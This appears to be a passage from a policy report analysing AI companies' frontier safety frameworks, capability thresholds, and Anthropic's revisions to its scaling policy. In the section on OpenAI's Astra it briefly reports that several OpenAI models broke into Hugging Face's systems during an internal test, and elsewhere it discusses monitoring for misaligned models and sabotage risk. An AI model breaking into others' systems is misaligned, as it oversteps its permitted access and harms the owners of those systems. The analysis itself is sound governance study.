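A company looking for public credit would have announced the ethics review. Google's silence about it suggests that the company acted on conviction, and that some limit on weapons work survived the deletion of the pledge. But Google may have expected a leak and feared bad publicity over "autonomous drone swarms". It may have hidden an ethical objection to avoid annoying the Pentagon during a larger negotiation, or it may really have been short of engineers. The minutes of the review, if published, would be better evidence than all the public statements together.

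Comparisons between customers are easier to find. If a company refuses one government but supplies another that plans the same use, it is basing the decision on something other than harm. Comparing when a company learned of a problem with when the public did would also help, as it would in the case of Unit 8200.

Finally, one can look at whether a company arranges to find out how its products are used. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, people chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. About three-quarters chose the even split. In another version, they couldn't see at first whether the option that paid them more would hurt the stranger, but they could click a button to find out for free. More than two in five didn't click, and selfish choices became much more common. Some people who were willing to be fair when they could see the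 harm preferred not to see it. A company with a harm-based limit should want audit rights and usage records, even if asking for them hurts the sale, because it can't apply the limit without them, while a company guarding its reputation may be safer not knowing. On Nimbus, Google's consultants recommended due diligence on how customers used the service, but Google signed a contract under which its staff expected to see very little.

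## How a capability threshold is meant to trigger safeguards

Developers learn what an AI model can do mostly after training it, from tests and from what users manage to get out of it. By setting a capability threshold, a company tries to decide in advance what it will do if the model turns out to be dangerous.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same steps. Staff describe a way AI could cause a disaster, then write a threshold describing the capability this would require. They test models for that capability, and someone judges whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company has to put safeguards in place, and a person or committee decides whether training or release can go ahead.

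OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest version it has published, though Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting it. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and EU law. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

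### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI sets a capability threshold for a risk only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and the ability involved must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be something people could not have caused with the tools available in 2021, and it must happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. The Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that oversees the framework, approves the descriptions of each threat.

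A lot depends on this step, because a danger that nobody lists has no threshold. OpenAI decided in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its criteria and now handles it through other rules, whereas Google has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model that was extraordinarily good at changing voters' minds might therefore set off Google's process without reaching any threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. (OpenAI does cover manipulation in its companion framework, where it also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.)

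Google tries to define each critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm. OpenAI has two levels, High for a model that makes existing dangers significantly worse and Critical for one that creates an unprecedented kind of danger. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It is Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

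OpenAI then runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that it treats as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. Its testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, since an attacker would try to get round refusals. The Safety Advisory Group can also order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI promises outside testing only where it thinks a release warrants it and a tester is available. There is some doubt about who does this work inside the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report.

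Google sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. Staff then assess how close the model is to that level, and if they find that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may change the alert threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but an outsider could not easily tell. Anthropic no longer fixes its tests in advance. Its experts gather the evidence they think relevant and write it up in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months.

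Someone then has to judge the results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group considers the scores but makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. Google assigns its decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name.

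Once a model crosses a threshold, the company needs safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and banning suspicious accounts. It also needs security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. For models that can act on their own, it may add monitoring to catch the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI's staff list each route to harm in a Safeguards Report, with evidence of how well the safeguards block it. The Safety Advisory Group can accept the report, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient, but OpenAI tells the group to aim for steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". To release a model at a critical level, Google's staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

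The last step is the decision on training and release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The same person appoints the group's members, for a year at a time. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic normally informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, after the chief executive and the officer have approved a report. At both companies, the person with the most power over a threshold also runs the business that would lose money from a delay. Nobody independent has to agree to the decision unless the directors step in, though one could argue that the person running the company should be responsible for it.

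OpenAI has since added to these steps. In November 2026 it said that models must pass a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and again before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
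| Levels | High and Critical | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons; one for each other domain | Critical levels, plus lower "tracked" levels in some domains |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust informed | An unnamed "governance function" |
| If safeguards are missing | High: no release. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No general halt; delays promised only in certain competitive situations | No outside release and, for AI research levels, no high-risk internal use; further training needs only security that Google finds adequate |
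| What the company publishes | Test results and reasoning for major releases, and safeguards for models above High | Risk Reports, with a notice wherever it has removed something | Aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

Companies that say they are ready to stop development mean very different things by it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight. The eight include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only OpenAI's current policy plainly requires a halt at a given level of ability.

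### OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- Equipped with tools, and with no human intervening, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a method of attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one whose owners have taken trouble to protect it.
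- Given only "a high level desired goal", it can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

A model would be Critical if it could break into most browsers and operating systems, even if it could not plan a campaign. A model would also be Critical if it could invent its own way into a particular power company when told to get in, even if it had never found a flaw in anything else.

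For cybersecurity at the High level, OpenAI lists requirements for security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, the only requirement it lists is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

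Read literally, this halt ends once OpenAI has written the standards down, even if it hasn't met them. The framework closes most of that gap with a general rule that a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, which OpenAI says also applies to models it forecasts will become Critical. But the 2025 text doesn't list those safeguards, because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI therefore decides both what would end the halt and when it has done enough. The instruction also doesn't define "further development", which could mean all work on the model or only the training that makes it more capable.

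### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. This is one of two conditions, either of which is sufficient.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate. Anthropic uses two baselines for the normal rate: the rate it would have expected and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, both without significant help from AI in the research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

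Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, which together have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which has the effect of 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

Progress at *r* times the normal rate gives a yearly gain of 9^*r*. Since 9^1.32 is about 18, an 18-fold gain in a year means progress was about a third faster than normal, not twice as fast.

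The same formula shows why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the overall rate of progress. Suppose AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms become 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient in a year, while computing power still triples. The total gain is 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate of progress and below the threshold. If computing power grows at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal rate, to reach the 81-fold threshold.

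In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the threshold further, so that AI doubling the rate of progress is not enough if progress is no faster than before. For example, if growth in computing power slowed, progress without AI's help might fall to 3-fold a year while AI kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate (since 3² = 9), but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may just stay steady. That seems a fair reading of the purpose, but it means AI could account for half of all progress without meeting the threshold, unless models could also replace the whole research staff.

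The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast. Google's nearest equivalent applies only after a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. A forecast gives a company more time to prepare, but colleagues with the same data can disagree about it, and outsiders cannot check it until later.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its own plan it will pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble, test whether its models behave as intended, and get better at finding holes in its own safeguards. It also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even teams backed by top-tier states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot commit to this alone. (Anthropic's original policy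 did include a promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.)

One duty does follow automatically. If Anthropic removes so much from a Risk Report on such a model that readers cannot judge its conclusions, it must show the removed material to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. It then asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the removals were justified.

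### Where the chain is weak

Most thresholds are worded in ways that different people could apply differently. OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many" or what makes a strategy "novel". It calls the cyber tiers in its companion framework measurable, but the top tier repeats the Critical wording almost exactly and adds no number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declares the Astra model Critical, and the expert tests it describes involved one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI may well have had more evidence, and it was erring on the side of caution. But with the same results, a company that wanted to delay the declaration could have argued that two systems were not "many".

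Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's doubling threshold is the most exact in any of the three frameworks, but the company has had to reword it twice since February 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". There is no agreed unit for AI capabilities as a whole, so two careful analysts could measure different rates of progress from the same models.

The tests are also much better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. OpenAI writes that some evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would do well on the test 95 per cent of the time and a harmless one 50 per cent of the time. If the model does badly, the chance that it is dangerous drops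 to about 2 per cent. If it does well, the chance rises only to 32 per cent. As harmless models improve and more of them do well, a good score becomes weaker evidence of danger, until the company can say only that it has failed to rule the danger out. OpenAI initially said this about Astra, and acted on it.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. If clumsy testing made dangerous models score low 40 per cent of the time, a low score in the example would leave a 17 per cent chance that the model was dangerous, hardly lower than before the test. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

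The most serious weakness, I think most critics would agree, is hard to fix with better tests, since it lies in who pays.

Declaring that a model has reached a threshold is expensive for the company. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting higher security standards in its research had "incurred great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The people who judge whether a model has reached a threshold work for the company that bears these costs.

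This matters even if they are honest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that declaring a threshold met would cost a company 100, and that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would do 2,000 worth of harm, 300 of it to the company itself. The company does better to declare once the chance of danger exceeds 100/300, or about 33 per cent, while the public would want it to declare at 100/2,000, or 5 per cent. Between those levels, the company has a reason to wait for more evidence even though the public has a reason to want safeguards now. In the keep, break or rewrite model, waiting amounts to a quiet breach that outsiders would find very hard to prove.

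Companies do not always follow this incentive. OpenAI did declare Astra Critical, and it says it has treated other models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. A declaration may also be good advertising, since customers may take it as a sign that the model is unusually capable. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also have far more reason to hesitate if crossing it halts development than if it leads to logging and outside review. A company can therefore make its framework easier to apply honestly by committing to less demanding responses.

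Anthropic has tried applying a safeguard without first declaring that a threshold has been reached. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which covered much of the same ground as the analysis the threshold would have required. This approach removes some of the temptation to avoid declaring that a threshold has been reached, though it is much easier to take with a report than with a halt in training.

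### Why the companies keep judgement in the process

In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It now considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid as well. Google says that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

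Tests of Astra show why a fixed score can be a poor trigger. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A rule tied to the original score would have correctly triggered safeguards for Astra, but it could just as easily have triggered them for a weaker model that had memorised the solutions.

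These are good arguments for using judgement, but not necessarily the company's own, because an outside body could weigh the same untidy evidence. Anthropic largely accepts this. It writes that third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate, partly because companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for now to review reports like its own, and it describes its outside reviews as an experiment.

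## How exceptions and revisions loosen a commitment

A company can loosen or drop a limit without breaking it, either by using an exception already in the document or by publishing a new version. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is useful for studying both, because the company has published nine versions since 2023 and logged the changes in each.

### Exceptions for reckless rivals

In the first version, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

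The policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless it was stopped, and AI would help to stop it. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible. Having careless competitors would hardly have been enough to claim this exception. Anthropic also said in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat its own models as less dangerous just because other companies' models were dangerous too.

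The October 2024 version had a much broader exception, also in a footnote. Any other developer could trigger it, not just a rogue state or other bad actor. The developer only had to pass, or be about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, so it might lower its requirements. It replaced its promise to consult governments first with a promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

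Anthropic described eleven notable changes in its log for that version but did not include the broader exception. In the summary at the front, it still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary and the log would not have learned that this commitment now depended on other companies.

OpenAI set out a competitor clause of its own in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, but it must first meet four conditions:

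- It rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

This is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote in one respect. The other developer must have released its system, which outsiders can see, whereas Anthropic could have relied on a forecast. The second condition also means that OpenAI can't use the clause in secret without breaking its own framework. But OpenAI does the confirming and assessing itself. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues,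 2025) analyses which actions the framework demands and which it merely allows or encourages, and reaches the conclusion in its title. The competitor clause gives that sweeping conclusion some support.

The third condition becomes weaker when several companies rely on it. Suppose one company releases a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and four others each relax their safeguards, adding one percentage point each. Each of the four can fairly call its own addition small, but together they raise the risk from 5 to 9 per cent. The fourth condition doesn't prevent this, because a company that only has to keep stronger safeguards than its weakest rival can lower them whenever that rival does.

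### The collective action argument

Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite by pointing to a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. In an example with invented figures, companies A and B are both close to building a dangerous model, and each can pause or continue. If they make the same choice, each earns 40. If only one continues, it earns 70 and the other earns 10. The danger costs each company 20 if only one continues and 30 if both do. The table gives A's result first and then B's.

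| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 40, 40 | −10, 50 |
| A continues | 50, −10 | 10, 10 |

If B pauses, A gets 50 by continuing and 40 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 10 by continuing and −10 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 10 each, although they would have got 40 each if both had paused.

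This result depends on how much danger A itself adds, so a reckless rival alone doesn't justify continuing. When B continues, A earns 30 more by continuing too, but loses 10 from the extra danger. If that loss were more than 30, A should pause even though B hasn't.

The table also leaves out losses to outsiders, so it explains why A wants to continue but not why anyone else should want it to. If outsiders lose ten times as much as A does, A's decision to follow B causes them to lose 100, while A gains only 30 in revenue that would otherwise have gone to B.

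Anthropic's case therefore also depends on its claim that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful competitor adds 2 percentage points through its own models, but its research and example take off 5, so the total is 17 per cent and a pause by the careful company would raise it to 20. If competition also makes the careless company hurry, and this adds 4 points, the total is 21 per cent and the careful company should pause.

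Nobody knows the real figures. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, but he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

The argument for loosening a commitment because of rivals holds if they are close behind and would continue regardless, and if the company's presence lowers the total risk. It is merely an excuse if the company has a comfortable lead or hasn't tried to find out whether the others would stop too. It is also a poor reason to drop safeguards that take little time or money, which a company can keep without falling behind.

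An offer to pause if the others do is one test of a company's sincerity. If B could trust such an offer from A, B would be choosing between 40 for pausing and 10 for continuing, so it would pause. But the offer works only on a rival that believes in the danger. A company that sees no danger expects 40 whether both pause or both continue, so it gains nothing from a deal. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, thinks some competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, probably only governments could get everyone to stop, and a company that believes this should lobby hard for them to do it.

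After the rewrite, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, thought Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own argument required. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promised a pause if safeguards were not ready |
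| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Stopped fixing tests in advance; allowed more time between tests; broadened the exception for rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; separated company plans from industry recommendations; added Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
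| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; let fewer staff see full Risk Reports |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current one on 2 December 2026.

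Early versions of Anthropic's safety framework sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Its models started at ASL-2. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, and to do the same for each later level. It dropped that promise in March 2025, about two months before it put ASL-3 safeguards into use, explaining that thresholds do not naturally fall into tidy levels. The same revision added a higher threshold for weapons and more detail about future safeguards, so Anthropic was still preparing for more dangerous models, but it no longer had a deadline for defining the next level's tests.

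The 14 May 2025 revision narrowed the set of attackers Anthropic had to guard against. The ASL-3 security standard required the company to protect a model's weights from theft by most attackers, including its own employees. The standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but the revision extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Later that month, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3.

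Anthropic called this a minor revision, and its reasons are plausible. The main danger at that level was that many people without expertise would get help with weapons, and they would be more likely to get around a public model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. Anthropic also thought excluding employees made little difference to the risk, because few of them could steal the weights.

The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before it had to meet it. Under the 2024 rules, if it had missed the standard, it would have had to find equivalent interim protections or delete the model's weights. Karnofsky has since written that people read the standard in different ways, and that one reading was achievable but not very ambitious, while another was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. The revision may therefore have cleared up a real confusion,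 but in a way that made compliance easier.

### Version 3.0

The summary of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still described it as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, in version 3.0, the company removed that language and the pause commitment.

It also divided its safeguards into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights is now only on the second list.

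GovAI notes that this reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of protection and could lower it if its competitors did less. Under the new one, it begins with a lower level and promises more only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. In effect, the exception in the 2024 footnote became the default. Anthropic gave up a promise about later models but did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

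In return, Anthropic took on new duties to inform the public. Its Risk Reports must cover certain models it uses only internally as well as those it sells, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic thinks the danger from the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Under the 2024 policy, the board had to approve any lowering of the safeguards but only had to consult the Trust, so this exception is now a little harder to use. It also leaves a more detailed public record than the old footnote would have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on how the policy had changed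 since the previous report.

The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The work is useful, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of finishing it. But the company chose the goal itself, and missing it would not have delayed any model.

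### Appendix A and the later revisions

Appendix A contains what remains of the pause commitment and covers three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It then promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were four months ahead and needed ten months to make its model safe, it would have to wait only about four months, because its competitors would have caught up by then.

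In the second situation, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does. The evidence requirement is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. If there were five and Anthropic were independently 90 per cent sure of each, it would be only 59 per cent sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

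The third is broader but weaker. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy for exactly this case, which it says has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky acknowledged that the appendix signals Anthropic's intentions more than it solves the coordination problem. He argued that Anthropic often can't tell how good its competitors' safeguards are, or even how capable their unreleased models are, and that a firmer promise could force a costly pause that nobody thought wise.

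The four revisions since then have loosened the policy in some ways and tightened it in others. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026 by pausing the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the weapons threshold and changed when Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a single model.

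Version 3.4 was more mixed. Anthropic now has to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, which helps readers. But it no longer has to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It must show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some details were too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a normal security concern, but the change means fewer people can spot a misleading omission. The remaining changes let several outside reviewers divide a report between them and let a report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication.

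### Was the promise ever binding?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the 2026 rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, so rules that would bind everyone were unlikely. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need later might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that the report's highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

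Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, which is a fair point in its favour.

Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023, added that staff were reluctant to declare a threshold reached because it could mean a halt lasting years, and that this reluctance was already distorting Anthropic's risk assessments and planning. He credited the old policy with pushing the company to build much stronger defences against misuse of its models for weapons, but he said this worked because the goal was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. In his view, a voluntary pause was never a core aim, and no leading company would stop for long on its own because of such a document. He wished the original policy had not seemed so much like a unilateral promise.

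That impression angered the critics. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, and that he should therefore hold it to account. Others said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. Another Anthropic employee argued that the policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, and that this had become very unlikely.

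The critics have the better case on the wording. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause", and that it expected most updates "to be incremental", for example adding a new safety level. Removing the central promise was not an incremental update. Anthropic can answer that it had reserved the right to revise the policy since the beginning and that the promise had been conditional since 2024. But the condition was in a footnote, which is a poor way to tell people that a promise they rely on has conditions. GovAI observed that many people believed the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

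GovAI's overall verdict was mixed. Its researchers disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that reports high risk and carries on will probably attract less scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than one that breaks a promise to pause. The researchers viewed the change more favourably after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

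### Open revision or quiet breach

GovAI compared three options Anthropic had if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment on paper and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and explain why, which was the option GovAI preferred.

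Open revision seems clearly better than a quiet breach because people can respond only to a change they know about. Employees can resign over a published revision, customers can leave, and legislators can stop relying on the withdrawn promise. Critics of version 3.0 could make their case in detail because Anthropic had published both the old text and the new.

In one respect, secretly breaking a rule does less damage than revising it. The rule still stands, so critics can use it against the company if they find out, and other companies still face the same expectation. That isn't a reason to prefer secrecy, but a revision lowers the expectation and so can do harm well beyond the company that makes it.

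The comparison also makes revision look better than it should, because the company could simply keep its promise. In the keep, break or rewrite model, a promise that is easy to rewrite is weak. Karnofsky considered leaving the old policy in place until Anthropic needed the exception. He thought this would not obviously have been wrong, but he rejected it because, he argued, the old requirements were already getting in the way of better safety work. His argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't test it because they can't see how the old policy affected work inside the company.

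Advance notice would make revisions easier to trust. In the first two versions of its framework, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Under version 3.4, it may publish them on the day they take effect, so the public may get no warning. A fixed notice period would be a small burden in most cases and would give people time to object. It would also make changing a standard just before a launch harder, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

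### Did other companies follow?

GovAI worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The worry was reasonable, because companies had copied Anthropic before. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version.

So far there is little evidence that Anthropic's competitors have copied its retreat. OpenAI wrote its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, and Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance a year before, so neither was following Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI says in its newer governance framework that it will continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Whether that framework's halt at the Critical level survives the current rewrite will be a better test of Anthropic's influence than anything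 its competitors have published so far.

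## What companies did when a danger threshold was reached

OpenAI has designated only one model, Astra, as Critical, so its promise to halt development at that level has been tested only once. Anthropic has acted twice on thresholds in its policy, for biological weapons in 2025 and for automated AI research in 2026. It has also held models back when no threshold required it.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model that is Critical for cybersecurity until it has specified suitable safeguards. When worrying test results for Astra came in at the start of August 2026, OpenAI had already stopped some training because several of its other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test in July.

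| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| By 30 July | Paused some training after the Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
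| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| By early November | Had released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

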